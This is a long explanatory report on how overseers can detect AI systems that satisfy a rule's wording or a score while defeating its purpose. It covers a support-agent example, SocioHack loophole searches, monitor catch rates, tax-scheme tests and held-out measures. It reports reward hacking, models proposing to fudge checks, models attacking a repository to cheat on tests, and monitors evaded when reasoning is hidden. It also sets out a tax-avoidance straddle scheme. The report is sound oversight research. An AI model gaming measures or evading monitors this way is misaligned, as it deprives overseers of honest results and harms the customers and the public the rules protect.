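# Detecting AI systems that keep to the letter of a rule and defeat its purpose

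## What a loophole exploit is and why it goes unnoticed

Organisations steer automated systems with written rules and numerical scores. A system that adjusts itself to raise a score can end up following every rule while producing a result the rule-makers did not want. Machine-learning researchers call this specification gaming or reward hacking; tax lawyers call the human version using a loophole. This report calls the person who has to notice it the *overseer*, who may be a regulator, compliance officer, developer or auditor. Overseers often have little evidence except the score, which the system has learned to raise.

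### A support agent that closes tickets early

Suppose a company puts an AI agent in charge of its customer-support queue. The company wants customers' problems solved, but solved problems are hard to count, so it measures the share of tickets closed within a day and trains the agent to raise it. At the start, the agent closes 60% of tickets within a day and solves 58% of the problems. After some weeks of training, it has learned to send a plausible first reply, close the ticket and invite the customer to reopen it if the problem persists. It now closes 95% of tickets within a day but solves 40% of the problems.

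Out of a thousand tickets, the agent closes 950 on time but solves only 400 problems, so at least 550 customers get a closed ticket and no solution. Before the change, that minimum was 20. Yet no instruction forbids any single step the agent takes. It may close a ticket once it has replied, and inviting the customer to write again is ordinary politeness.

The *rule* here is the company's written instruction to answer tickets and close them within a day. Its *purpose* is the result the company wanted, which was solved problems. The *measure* is what the company uses to score compliance or success, in this case the share of tickets closed in time. A *loophole exploit* is a strategy that satisfies the written rule or the measure but defeats the purpose. In *The Coming AI Hackers*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier (2021) uses "hack" in nearly the same sense: "following the rules, but subverting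 their intent". In machine learning, *reward hacking* means scoring well on a training or test measure by a route the designers did not intend.

Some attempted exploits fail. *hacktrace* (2026), a study of how to train monitors for code-writing systems, labels attempted shortcuts separately from exploits that work. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld's *EvilGenie* (2025), a set of programming problems for testing coding agents, includes cases where the agent tried to hack and still failed the visible tests. An overseer who checks only the high scorers will miss these failed attempts, which can be the earliest warning.

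### Secret rule-breaking and accepted use

If the support agent altered the log so that late tickets appeared to close on time, it would be secretly breaking a rule. The alteration may be hard to discover, but an investigator who finds it can point to the rule it broke. Volkswagen's emissions software, which Schneier uses to illustrate hacking, is this kind of case because it broke the law. With early closing, the investigator can have a complete and accurate log and still have to argue about what the company meant.

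The agent might also move password resets to the front of the queue, answer them from a template, and reach 80% closed and 78% solved. Perhaps nobody at the company had thought of this, but the people who made the rule would be pleased and would accept this use of it.

A surprising solution is therefore not necessarily an exploit. In *Specification gaming*, a post by researchers at the AI company DeepMind, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) place a robot arm's trick with a toy block on the same spectrum as Move 37, which astonished Go experts when the program AlphaGo played it in its second game against Lee Sedol. They say they have no objective way to tell such solutions apart. This hardly matters in Go, because the rules state the purpose completely and any winning move, however strange, has served it. A support desk has no complete statement of its purpose, so somebody has to judge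 what the makers would have accepted.

That judgement can change with time. Schneier on Security's *Hacking the Tax Code* describes taxpayers who prepaid their 2018 property taxes in 2017, before a new cap on deductions took effect. The US tax authority ruled within weeks that most of these payments did not qualify. Other loopholes are never ruled on and slowly become normal practice, and a few are approved later, once a lobby forms to support them. An overseer has a much stronger case for calling something an exploit if the makers wrote down the rule's purpose beforehand.

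### How training finds a strategy nobody asked for

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and score. The system makes several attempts at a task, a program scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the system's internal numbers so that the better attempts become more likely. In a common version, the push given to each attempt depends on its score minus the average of the group:

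adjustment = score − average score

Suppose an agent scores 58%, 61%, 60% and 81% on four attempts at a batch of tickets, and the last score is high because it happened to close many tickets early. Each adjustment is the score minus the 65% average, which gives −7, −4, −5 and +16. The number of problems solved is not part of this calculation. The +16 makes early closing more likely in the next round, so more attempts include it and training strengthens it again.

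Such drift has happened in practice. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, retells OpenAI's account of why several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins. OpenAI had built a scoring model to encourage a "nerdy" persona, and the model gave higher scores to answers that mentioned mischievous creatures. Training reinforced these mentions, and OpenAI used some of the resulting text to train further models. A goblin in a spreadsheet tutorial is much easier to notice than a ticket closed a few hours too soon.

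The problem can also arise without reinforcement learning. Rogero cites a model trained on labelled chest scans to detect pneumonia. Some hospitals had more pneumonia than others, so the model had partly learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from. It did much worse on scans from unfamiliar hospitals.

Better training can make loophole exploits more likely. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution that a poorer one would miss. A gap in the rule that did no harm with last year's system can therefore start to matter after an upgrade.

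An AI system can exploit a loophole without intending to cheat. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) lists four things an agent must do to exploit one deliberately: represent its own goals, infer the other party's goals, recognise that the two conflict, and spot the ambiguity in the instruction. Trial and error guided by a score can produce the same behaviour without any of these steps, so an overseer cannot count on finding a point at which the system decided to exploit the loophole.

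### Why the resulting system is opaque

A human clerk who closed tickets early would know why, and might have told a colleague or left an email. The trained agent's habit is stored in a very large set of numbers that training has adjusted, with no written plan or statement of intent. Schneier gives the example of Deep Patient, which researchers trained on the records of about 700,000 people. It predicted diseases well, including schizophrenia, which doctors find very hard to foresee, but it gave no reasons for its predictions. An *opaque optimiser* is a system like this, which learns its strategy by maximising a score and gives no reliable account of that strategy.

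Many language models write out a *chain of thought*, the text a model produces while working towards an answer, and this text sometimes describes an exploit openly. Rogero reprints passages from OpenAI models in training containing proposals to "fudge" a check or make it always return true, and cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit written rationale. Thaman's reading is that models often present the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. An open description of an exploit is therefore good evidence when there is one, but its absence proves very little.

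Sometimes no step looks wrong by itself. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* gives an example in which a sentence assigns a tax bracket based on conditions of the form "A and B or C". A reader could defensibly group this as "(A and B) or C" or as "A and (B or C)". An agent that exploits the loophole uses the first grouping when that gives the lower tax and the second when the percentages are swapped. Each tax return rests on a reasonable interpretation, so an overseer can detect the exploit only by comparing the two returns.

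### Why the measure alone cannot reveal an exploit

Suppose the overseer's dashboard shows only that 95% of tickets were closed within a day. The early-closing agent gets this result while solving 40% of problems. An honest agent that had improved and now solved 93% would get the same result, so the overseer can't use it to tell the two agents apart.

A *monitor* is a person, program or model that examines a system's behaviour and flags suspected exploits. Its *catch rate*, also called recall, is the share of real exploits that it flags. Its *false-alarm rate* is the share of honest cases that it flags, and its *precision* is the share of flagged cases that are real exploits. For example, if a monitor examines 100 exploits and 900 honest cases, and flags 80 of the exploits and 45 of the honest cases, it has a catch rate of 80%, a false-alarm rate of 5% and a precision of 80 out of 125, or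 64%.

If the monitor uses only scores, and exploits and honest successes have the same distribution of scores, then the catch rate equals the false-alarm rate at any threshold. Precision falls to 10%, the share of exploits in the population, which is the same as flagging cases at random.

A jump from 60% to 95% in a few weeks is suspicious because we know support desks normally improve more slowly. That knowledge is an assumption about how the measure relates to the purpose, and it is not in the score. An agent whose score rose gradually over a year would not raise this suspicion.

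*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) considers an agent that sees only an observed reward, which may differ from the true one. It proves that, without some assumption about how the two can differ, no strategy is safe in the worst case. The paper's example is a household robot that receives a high reward for standing in the shower. That reward may be false, but if the robot switches to baking cakes, the reward for cakes may be the false one instead, and the robot can't tell which from the observed rewards. The theorem is about an agent choosing what to do, but an overseer who sees the same rewards has the same problem.

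Detection therefore needs another way to observe whether the purpose was met, and the most direct is to look at results. The company could telephone a sample of customers a week later and ask whether their problem went away. If the answers do not count towards the agent's score and the agent cannot see them, this is a *held-out measure*, a check on the purpose that is independent of the score. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built an early version in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small simulated worlds that each have a performance function hidden from the agent. Such a check gives strong evidence but not proof. *EvilGenie* reports three cases in which a coding agent used a shortcut that did not solve the problem in general but passed both the visible and hidden tests because the test cases were badly distributed.

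The overseer can also examine the agent's actions, such as how long it waits between replying and closing, or read its chain of thought. She may be able to inspect its internal activity, the numerical signals inside the model as it works. Some harm is visible only across a whole market, where prices can move in a harmful direction even though each trading or pricing system may look unremarkable alone.

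How often an overseer catches exploits depends heavily on what it can see. Bercovich and colleagues' *Terminal Wrench* (2026) is a collection of exploits by agents working at a computer's command line. A language model acting as monitor caught 82% of them at a 5% false-alarm rate when it could read the agent's full reasoning, but only 44% when it could see just the actions and their results. When the researchers instead rewrote the reasoning to remove open mentions of hacking, detection fell most for the exploits that closely resembled legitimate work, which are the ones most similar to the support agent's.

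### Why unforeseen exploits are harder

An *unforeseen exploit* is a loophole exploit of a kind the overseer had not thought of when the rule and the monitor were built. It is harder to catch because people build detectors from past cases. A compliance officer writes alerts for schemes she has read about, and an engineer trains a classifier on labelled examples. People also decide what to log based on earlier problems, so the evidence of a new exploit may be in data that nobody kept.

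Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) measured how narrow such learning can be in *RH-Detect*. They converted eleven public datasets of reward hacking to one format and trained a small language model to answer yes or no when asked whether a case was a hack. They measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen hack a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest case. Random guessing would score 0.5.

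| Training of the detector | Free-form cases | Multiple-choice cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.783 | 0.587 |
| On free-form cases | 0.997 | 0.445 |
| On multiple-choice cases | 0.492 | 0.999 |

Training made the detector nearly perfect on the format used in training but left it at or below chance on the other, worse than with no training. The comparison changes more than the format, since sycophancy (agreeing with the user whatever the facts) occurs only among the multiple-choice cases. A milder test left out one of six free-form datasets at a time. The detector's score then rose on five of the omitted datasets, by 0.005 to 0.239, and fell by 0.140 on the sixth. These results come from one small model and one simple training method, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other detectors. Even so, for any detector, a score of 0.99 on familiar cases is almost no evidence of how well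 it will detect the next kind of exploit.

Repairs have the same weakness. A *patch* is a change to a rule, measure or system meant to close a loophole. The robot arm that Krakovna and colleagues compare with Move 37 was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one, and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. It flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. In hindsight, the obvious patch is to require that the red block's top face be above its bottom face and that the bottom face line up with the blue block. The designers already knew this about stacking, but it had not occurred to them that they needed to write it down.

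### From toy blocks to tax codes

Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 such examples by 2020. In a boat-racing game, designers gave an agent points for hitting green blocks along the track, to help it learn the course, and the boat went round in circles hitting the same blocks. A simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. These exploits were easy to discover because anyone who watched the video could see, whatever the score, that the boat was not racing. An exploit is harder to notice when human judgment is itself the measure. People judged from a camera image whether a simulated hand had grasped an object, and the hand learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it appeared to be grasping it.

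Schneier's essay of the following year extended the idea to any system of rules, especially tax codes and financial regulation. He distinguishes a mere bug from a loophole, which someone can exploit for profit. A drafting error in the 2017 US tax law classed military death benefits as earned income and left bereaved families with bills of $10,000 or more. This defeated the law's purpose, but it was only a bug because nobody could profit from it. The "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich" was a loophole that let companies move profits through Irish and Dutch subsidiaries to places with little or no tax. Thousands of tax lawyers already search for more loopholes. Schneier feared that a machine would do the same search at computer speed, against institutions that had not corrected the death-benefits error in almost four years.

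He expected AI systems to find loopholes without being told to look, and this has since happened in simulation. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) saw models rediscover loopholes that real regulators had later closed, as they report in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. He also thought that the ambiguity of human rules would protect them for a while. That now looks doubtful, because those models worked from regulations in ordinary language, and language models in other experiments have used ambiguous instructions to their own advantage. His claim that an AI has no concept of cheating is hard to reconcile with models that write "Let's hack" in their reasoning.

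He wrote in 2021 that fully autonomous cyberattacks were years away. Rogero records one in July 2026, when OpenAI models attacked the model repository Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on tests they had been given. There is less evidence so far for his guess that finance would come first. Most of the recent cases in Rogero's survey come from programming tasks and tests, but that may only be because researchers look hardest there.

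The most important expectation for an overseer is that some exploits will never be discovered, but this is almost impossible to test. People can measure the *detection delay*, the time between when an exploit starts and when someone able to stop it recognizes it. According to Rogero, OpenAI's models misused an internal software-management system for more than two months before a crash revealed it. That was closer to secret rule-breaking than to a loophole exploit, and it happened inside the company that was training the models.

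Schneier expected the defenders to win in the end, because a legislator or watchdog could run the same search on a draft law and publish the loopholes before anyone used them.

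## Searching for loopholes before a rule or system is in use

To run the search Schneier had in mind, an overseer needs a model of the rule that an optimiser can attack without hurting anyone. The support-desk company could build one from old tickets before its agent deals with real customers. A program would play the customers, and the agent would earn a point for each ticket closed within a day. After some rounds of training, somebody would read the plans that had earned the most points. Early closing would probably be among them, and the company, now aware of the exploit, could change the measure or write an alert for it before launch.

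People already search rules for loopholes by hand. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), for instance, sets out strategies that firms might use to get around the EU's AI Act. An optimiser can try many more plans than a committee can, but it searches only the situations its model includes. For example, if the simulated customers never write in a second time, the search will miss any exploit that depends on what happens when customers write in again.

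### How SocioHack runs the search

Liu and colleagues ran their loophole experiments in SocioHack, a collection of 72 simulated rule systems in three sets. The 32 historical systems are based on real rules, including airline ticket contracts, the salary cap in American basketball and a US securities rule on share sales by company insiders. The researchers removed the amendments that had closed each loophole and kept them as an answer key. For the 20 synthetic systems, a language model (GPT-5.1) wrote new institutions that each contained a known type of loophole, such as an eligibility threshold that people can stay just below, and human annotators checked the result. The 20 fictional systems are the synthetic ones reset in invented worlds, such as a magical academy, with the numbers and logic unchanged.

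The model in training is Qwen3-30B-A3B, a fairly small model whose weights anyone can download. It receives the text of the rule, the table of points and all the patches so far. Its task is to write a plan that scores well, with no mention of loopholes. It does not receive the answer key, the list of actions that the simulator recognises, or the rules for how those actions change the simulated world.

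In each round the model writes six plans in ordinary prose. A second language model, Gemini-3-flash, acts as the simulator. It matches each plan to actions on the hidden list, works out the consequences and adds up the points. The training reward is then:

reward = eligibility + rank in the group

A plan that breaks a patch gets no reward. Any other plan's reward is its eligibility plus its rank. Eligibility is 1 if the plan beats the best score so far and 0.5 if it does not, and rank runs from 0 to 1 according to the plan's place among the group's scores. If the record is 200 points, a plan that earns 260 and leads its group gets 1 + 1 = 2, while a plan in the middle of the group with 150 points gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. As with the ticket agent, the training procedure then subtracts the group average, without taking the rule's purpose into account.

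After each round, Gemini-3-flash writes a patch for every exploit that worked. The model searching for loopholes sees these patches in the next round and has to find new exploits, because the old ones no longer earn anything. A normal run has ten rounds and produces sixty plans for each rule system.

### What the search recovered

On the historical systems, the trained model's plans matched 61.25% of the amendments in the answer key, which is the share of known loopholes the search found. Of the plans it produced, 90.85% matched at least one amendment. Liu and colleagues call this precision, but it only measures agreement with the key, and nobody established that each plan would have worked.

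The table compares training with three ways of generating the same number of plans, sixty, from a model whose weights stay fixed. The first asks for all sixty at once. The second keeps prompting the model as the list of patches grows. The third is an evolutionary search, in which a language model combines and alters the best plans so far. Each figure is the percentage of known patches that the method matched.

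| Method | Historical | Synthetic | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixty plans at once | 53.75 | 44.15 | 60.60 |
| Repeated prompting with patches | 42.81 | 46.46 | 50.92 |
| Evolutionary search | 53.44 | 52.39 | 59.49 |
| Training | 61.25 | 51.95 | 52.10 |

Training beat the best alternative by 7.5 points on the historical set. It was level with evolutionary search on the synthetic set and did 8.5 points worse than asking sixty times on the fictional set. Four other open-weight models recovered between 46% and 52% of the historical amendments after training, which is less than Qwen3-30B-A3B recovered without it, so the choice of model mattered about as much as the training.

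Harsher penalties did little to stop the search for loopholes. In the social-media system, for example, a plan loses 10 points if the platform removes its content and 100 if the platform suspends the account. Multiplying all such penalties by up to 20 delayed the first successful loophole but hardly changed the share of amendments recovered. This makes sense if the penalties fall mainly on open breaches, which a loophole exploit avoids. Changes to the training itself also had small effects. The largest came from making the model's writing less random, which cut the share recovered from 70% to 57% on three high-stakes systems because the model tried fewer different things.

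Liu and colleagues also asked the model to review its own exploits, and it flagged only 37% of them as exploitative. It did well when a plan contained explicit legal or ethical language, but badly when the exploit depended on an ambiguous procedure or on how two institutions interact. Refusals were no better as a safeguard, because models often refused a blunt request to hack the system and find a loophole but almost never refused to write a high-scoring plan, even when that plan relied on a loophole.

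### How much the model may have remembered

The historical loopholes had all appeared in news reports, forums or policy documents, so Qwen's training text may well have included many of them. One plan for the airline system recommends "hidden city" ticketing, the usual name for buying a cheap connecting flight and getting off at the connection. The model is unlikely to have invented that term. In the pharmaceutical-patent system, the loopholes were also found in an order that matches real reforms of 2003 and 2013, then measures that Congress has only debated. Liu and colleagues see this as the search following the same sequence as regulation, but a model that had read about the reforms could produce the same order from memory.

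Training loses its lead on sets where the loophole has no published history, as we would expect if training had mostly helped the model recall what it already knew. Liu and colleagues instead argue that a planted system contains one main loophole, which leaves little else to find. That could explain a tie, but not why training fell behind on the fictional set.

But memory of particular cases can't explain how an untrained model matched 60.6% of the patches in invented worlds. Liu and colleagues also trained a model on the historical set alone and tested it on the sets with planted loopholes, where its best version beat direct training by more than 15 points. The model seems to have learned something general, although picking the best of several saved versions inflates the result. These figures are also quite noisy. Asking sixty times scored 16 points higher on one of the synthetic and fictional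 sets than on the other, even though both contain the same loopholes.

Published loopholes in the model's training text probably explain a good part of the 61.25%, but the experiment doesn't show how much. A better test would use only loopholes that became public after the developers collected that text. For an overseer checking a new rule, the untrained model's results on the planted sets are a safer guide than the 61.25% on historical loopholes.

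### New plans and model judges

After removing near-duplicates, Liu and colleagues report that 12.8% of the trained model's exploits on the historical set were novel, as were about a third on each of the other sets. They counted an exploit as novel if it matched no patch in the answer key. The only check on whether such exploits would work was a feasibility grade from Gemini-3-flash on a scale of 1 to 4. Exploits from training averaged 2.8 on the historical set and 1.9 on the fictional one.

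SocioHack's simulator gives points only for actions on a hidden list, which its builders wrote in advance. The model can combine these actions in ways nobody expected, but an action the builders never imagined earns nothing unless Gemini classifies it as one on the list. SocioHack therefore tests for unexpected combinations of known actions more than for wholly unforeseen actions.

Gemini-3-flash also decides whether a plan matches a patch. It agreed with human annotators on 93 of 100 sampled pairs, though two annotators working separately had agreed with each other on only 83. Its mistakes can inflate the results. In three of the pairs, it counted a plan as an exploit when the plan only did what the amendment required, such as removing pre-ticked consent boxes. Broad plans may also get too much credit. One airline plan matched nine of the ten amendments, partly because it advised travellers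 to compare fuel surcharges, as any careful shopper would.

Since Gemini awards the points, the model might also be learning what Gemini scores highly instead of what the rule permits. To test this, the researchers showed the model 441 pairs of plans and asked which would score higher. It was right 53.7% of the time, and most of its answers reflected a bias towards the plan shown first. The researchers take this as evidence that the model isn't learning Gemini's preferences, but the evidence is fairly weak, because trial and error can push a model towards plans that score well without teaching it to predict the scores.

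### Patching the wording or the mechanism

A search for loopholes is useful only if the overseer can act on what it finds. Banning each exploit as it is found may not be enough, because the ban covers only the form already seen and the agent can switch to another. Suppose the support-desk company reads the simulated plans and adds a rule that no ticket may close within four hours of the first reply. The agent will learn to wait four hours. If the company then bans invitations to reopen the ticket, the agent will leave out the invitation.

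The loophole exists because a closed ticket counts whether or not the agent has solved the problem. To remove it, the company has to change the measure, for example by counting a ticket only if the customer has not written again within a week. This patch would be imperfect too, because it would give the agent a reason to make writing again difficult, but closing a ticket would no longer be enough for it to count.

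Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern when they simulated five historical systems for 100 rounds. The pharmaceutical-patent system models the Hatch–Waxman Act, the US law on how generic drugs reach the market. A drug company that sues a generic rival over a patent can delay the rival's approval for 30 months, and companies had found ways to obtain several of these delays. The first patch in the simulation allowed only one, as Congress did in 2003. The next patches limited payments to rivals for staying off the market, which the Supreme Court opened to antitrust challenge in 2013. Later patches dealt with small reformulations that extend a drug's protection and with moving patients to a slightly changed product.

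These all gain the company more months without a competitor, and each month is worth the same however it is gained. Patching one leaves the reward for delay in place, so the model moves on to another. By the end, the model had produced 64 distinct loopholes and the system had accumulated 58 patches. Liu and colleagues explain that many patches targeted the visible feature that had earned points. Later plans complied with the wording of those patches but still used the same mechanism.

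The patches had some effect. Scores peaked in round 12 and then declined, and no plan passed in the last round. The finding that the mechanism survived is based on the researchers' observations of late plans that scored badly. It is good evidence that attempts to exploit a rule continue after it is patched, but weaker evidence that they still succeed.

An overseer can check her patch by running the search again on the amended rule and looking at where the best new plan gets its points. If the source is the same as before, she has probably fixed the wording but not the mechanism behind the loophole. Some tax codes try to address the mechanism directly, with a general clause against arrangements whose main purpose is to avoid tax.

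### Real tax schemes

Tax schemes are a harder test than SocioHack's deliberately compact historical rules, because a scheme may depend on the exact words of statutes and rulings that run to hundreds of pages. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tests whether language models can check and invent such strategies, using a dataset of 36 real American schemes called Shelter Check. Most come from the US tax authority's public list of transactions that taxpayers must report. The public descriptions deliberately leave out details, so each scheme took at least nine hours of expert work to reconstruct. The dataset excludes schemes that rely on an uncertain asset price, because those do not depend on the words of the law.

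Each file contains the relevant legal texts, the taxpayer's starting position and goals, the steps of the scheme, a legal analysis, and an altered version of one step that would make the scheme fail. The researchers asked models separately whether a scheme was *viable* (someone could reasonably defend it) and whether it was *correct* (it would hold up in court). Many real schemes are viable without being correct, and the people who use them hope not to be audited. The table shows how many of the 36 schemes each model accepted without seeing the expert analysis.

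| Model | Real scheme: viable | Real scheme: correct | Broken scheme: viable | Broken scheme: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 35 | 26 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude 4 (Anthropic) | 35 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 (Google) | 34 | 31 | 14 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 36 | 26 | 31 | 11 |

A tax lawyer would have scored zero in both right-hand columns. The three reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, called between 12 and 20 broken schemes viable. They have zeros in the last column because the researchers rewrote the schemes until all three models stopped calling any of them correct. In early versions, the models had kept assuming extra facts that would rescue a broken scheme. Llama, which was not used in the rewriting, called 11 broken schemes correct. The rewriting may also have lowered the number that the reasoning models called viable, so new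 schemes could fool them more often.

An automated search for loopholes produces many bad ideas, so it needs a filter. Suppose a model proposes 100 schemes and 30 of them work. At the rates in the table, o3 would pass 29 of the working schemes and 23 of the broken ones. An expert would then read 52 schemes, of which 56% work. With Claude 4, she would read about 68, of which 43% work. These figures hold only if ordinary bad ideas are as easy to reject as the specially written ones.

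The models did no better at grading whole schemes on the expert's scale of 0 to 3. The rank correlation between the reasoning models' grades and the expert's ranged from 0.30 to 0.48, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Claude 4 graded half of the schemes higher than the expert did.

### The scheme that nobody had seen before

Blair-Stanek and colleagues also tested whether models could invent all or part of a scheme. When they removed one step from a known scheme, even the best models supplied an equivalent step only slightly more than half the time. They then gave two older models, o1-preview and Claude 3.5, just the legal texts, the starting position and the goals, and asked for a complete scheme. The expert gave the top grade to 11 of o1-preview's 36 schemes and to 7 of Claude 3.5's. A scheme could get the top grade without resembling the original, as long as it worked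 under the given texts and made economic sense.

One of o1-preview's schemes appears to be new. It uses a common trust fund, in which several parties pool their investments, and a straddle, a pair of contracts in which one side gains exactly what the other loses. Say the taxpayer owns 90% of the fund and each side of the straddle moves by $100. (These figures are only an illustration.)

- The fund sells the losing side, and the taxpayer reports 90% of the loss, or $90.
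- The other parties put more money into the fund, and the taxpayer's share drops to 10%.
- Later in the same tax year, the fund sells the winning side, and the taxpayer reports 10% of the gain, or $10.

The straddle as a whole has made nothing, but the taxpayer has a net loss of $80 to set against other income. Congress had restricted straddles, and the scheme avoids the restriction by selling both sides within one year.

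The researchers searched court decisions, tax-authority documents and other sources and found no sign of the scheme. They can't rule out that private planning papers were in the training data, though tax advisers guard such papers closely. In an article listed in TaxProf Blog's *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2026), they recall their 2022 prediction that AI would generate tax strategies from the text of the law alone. The prediction has come true in a limited sense, because an expert had already picked the few relevant texts out of a vast body of law, cut them down to the useful passages and stated a goal that she knew was reachable. A tax authority checking a draft law would have to choose the texts and the goal without knowing where the loophole was.

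It is also one scheme out of 72, and other tax lawyers might grade it differently. Still, the result shows that a model can find a workable exploit that its overseers had not listed, and SocioHack does not show this. These models date from 2024 and 2025. This year's models may do much better, but nobody seems to have published a rerun of the tests on them.

### Translating the law into code

Another approach is to write the law as a program and have a computer search it for loopholes. Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025), in *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?*, did this for about a dozen legal sources on how multinational companies are set up and taxed. Their program can create a subsidiary, license a patent to it or transfer the patent. Each move must satisfy the encoded law of the country concerned, and the program records the provisions it used. The search generates many corporate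 structures and calculates the profit from each after tax and set-up costs.

The researchers then kept only the structures that did business in all four of the model's main markets. These are economically equivalent, so under a neutral law they should all leave roughly the same profit. When the researchers sorted them by profit, they saw sharp steps instead of a nearly flat line. They looked for provisions that turned up unusually often above a step. Structures in the most profitable group used one provision of Dutch corporate tax law an average of about 2.9 times, compared with 0.1 to 0.6 times in the other groups. A rule-learning program then extracted the pattern known as the Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich, in which an Irish company managed from Bermuda licenses a patent to a Dutch company, which licenses it on to others.

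Comparing equivalent arrangements is the most useful part, because it needs no list of known schemes. However, the researchers chose this case in advance and encoded the laws that make it possible, so they tested whether the search could recover a known scheme from a small set of rules. They ran the search on a finite sample of structures under one reading of the law, and they said the main bottleneck was translating the law into code.

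Part of that bottleneck has since eased. *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) tested models that turned US tax forms and their instructions into programs. GPT-6 got 66% of tax returns completely right when it filled them in directly, with web search. When it first translated the forms into a program, 95% were completely right after one attempt, and 100% after it corrected the program against a separate set of worked returns. The test set has 51 returns, but the published percentages fit totals of 50 for the direct answers and 40 for the programs, so the two sets of results may not cover the same returns.

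The result is less helpful for finding loopholes than it seems. Forms are much easier to translate than statutes, because the tax authority has already decided what the statute means. Han and colleagues also point out that matching the form on a finite set of returns does not prove that the program matches it for every taxpayer. A loophole could easily lie in a case that no test return covers. *Know Your Limits* (2026) still names translation as the primary bottleneck for legal reasoning more widely.

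Even a perfect translator would have to choose between readings when a rule is ambiguous. Yadamsuren, Platt and Diaz (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency*, examined a US rule that exempts part of the profit on selling a home from tax. In their example, a husband has lived in his house for years and his new wife for only one, and they sell because her job moves. The statute can be read as exempting $500,000 for the couple, or $250,000 for him and $125,000 for her, a total of $375,000. On a profit of $450,000, nothing is taxable under the first reading and $75,000 is taxable under the second. GPT-4o detected the conflict with only one of three prompting methods. A program detected it every time, but the researchers already knew about the conflict and had written both readings into the program. The tax authority had settled on the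 second reading by regulation.

This suggests deliberately encoding several readings of a rule. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) had nine language models encode ten provisions of EU law. A solver, a program that works through logical possibilities, then listed the cases on which any two versions disagreed. Versions with a similar structure could still decide cases differently, and some of the disagreements matched real controversies among legal commentators. An overseer could use such a list to find ambiguities that an agent might exploit, but the list would miss any loophole that all nine versions share.

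### When the search finds nothing

Suppose an overseer thinks there is an even chance that a draft rule contains a loophole. She runs a search that would find such a loophole 61% of the time, and it finds nothing. If the search never raises a false alarm, the chance that there is still a loophole is:

0.5 × 0.39 / (0.5 × 0.39 + 0.5) = 28%

The search has been useful because it lowered the chance of a loophole from 50% to 28%, but that is still a considerable risk. The 61% detection rate also comes from loopholes that people had already found and published. If the search would find only 20% of unfamiliar kinds of loopholes, the same calculation gives a remaining chance of 44%, and she has learned very little.

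She also can't assume that the search would report no loopholes in a sound rule. Every system in SocioHack contains at least one loophole, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the search raises false alarms on rules that have none. A language model asked for sixty plans will write sixty plans, so the search reports no loopholes only if a judge, human or automated, rejects them all.

If a solver has worked through every case that the program allows, the overseer can make the stronger claim that the program contains no exploit of the kind she specified. That claim holds only under the readings she encoded, and it does not cover anything the translation left out. Fratrič and colleagues sampled structures rather than checking all of them, so a similar search that found no exploit would not support even this claim.

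If the search finds no loopholes, the overseer can test how well it detects them by planting loopholes in copies of the rule and running the same search on those. Her report could then state that sixty plans from a named model, under one reading of the rule, contained no exploit that her experts accepted, and that the same search found 11 of the 20 planted loopholes.

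## Checking results the system is not scored on

If a search finds only 11 of 20 planted loopholes, the overseer has to assume that it missed some real ones too. Once the system is in use, she can look for them by checking whether the rule's purpose is being met, which doesn't require knowing how an exploit works. If many customers still have the problem when the support-desk company makes its follow-up calls, something is wrong, whether the agent closed the tickets early or used a trick that nobody has thought of. A held-out measure is therefore one of the few ways to catch an unforeseen exploit, though it doesn't show what caused the failure.

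### Building a second measure

The overseer first has to describe the purpose as something a person could observe. For a support desk, staff can call customers and ask whether they still have the problem, whereas "good service" is too vague to check. The overseer then needs a way to check that the agent can neither see nor influence, so staff should choose whom to call at random, and only after the tickets close. If the agent could tell beforehand who would get a call, it might treat those customers differently from everyone else.

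Both measures should cover the same kind of work over the same period. The overseer then subtracts one from the other:

gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

Suppose a company has a coding agent write its payroll software. The agent can run 100 checks as often as it likes, and the company withholds another 100. The finished program passes 92% of the visible checks and 61% of the held-out ones, a gap of 31 points. When the company's own programmers did similar jobs under the same conditions, their gap was 5 points. The agent's gap is 26 points larger than we would expect from honest work.

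That is a good reason to investigate, but the overseer should first rule out some innocent explanations:

- The held-out checks may simply be harder. A program that she knows to be good should pass both sets about equally often.
- A held-out check may demand something the instructions never mentioned, such as a rounding rule for part-time staff.
- Some of the checks may be broken, or may need a file that is missing from the test machine.
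- The two sets may cover different cases. If the held-out ones all come from December, they may involve bonuses that the visible ones do not.
- The agent may have tried honestly and lacked the skill.
- The gap may be chance, which depends on the number of checks.

If these explanations don't hold, she can read the failed cases. If the program correctly pays every employee in the visible checks but gets most others wrong, it has probably been fitted to those checks.

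The comparison with honest work matters because honest work has a gap too. In *hacktrace*, eight training runs labelled honest had gaps of 8 to 25 points between passing the visible tests and passing all tests. Eight of the nine runs labelled as hacking had gaps of 85 to 98 points, but the ninth's was only 33. The payroll agent's 31 points would lie between the two groups. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, most runs also did at least slightly worse on fresh data, and the runs that a judge labelled as hacks did much worse. However, the judge had seen the fresh-data scores, so its labels are not independent evidence that a large gap means a hack.

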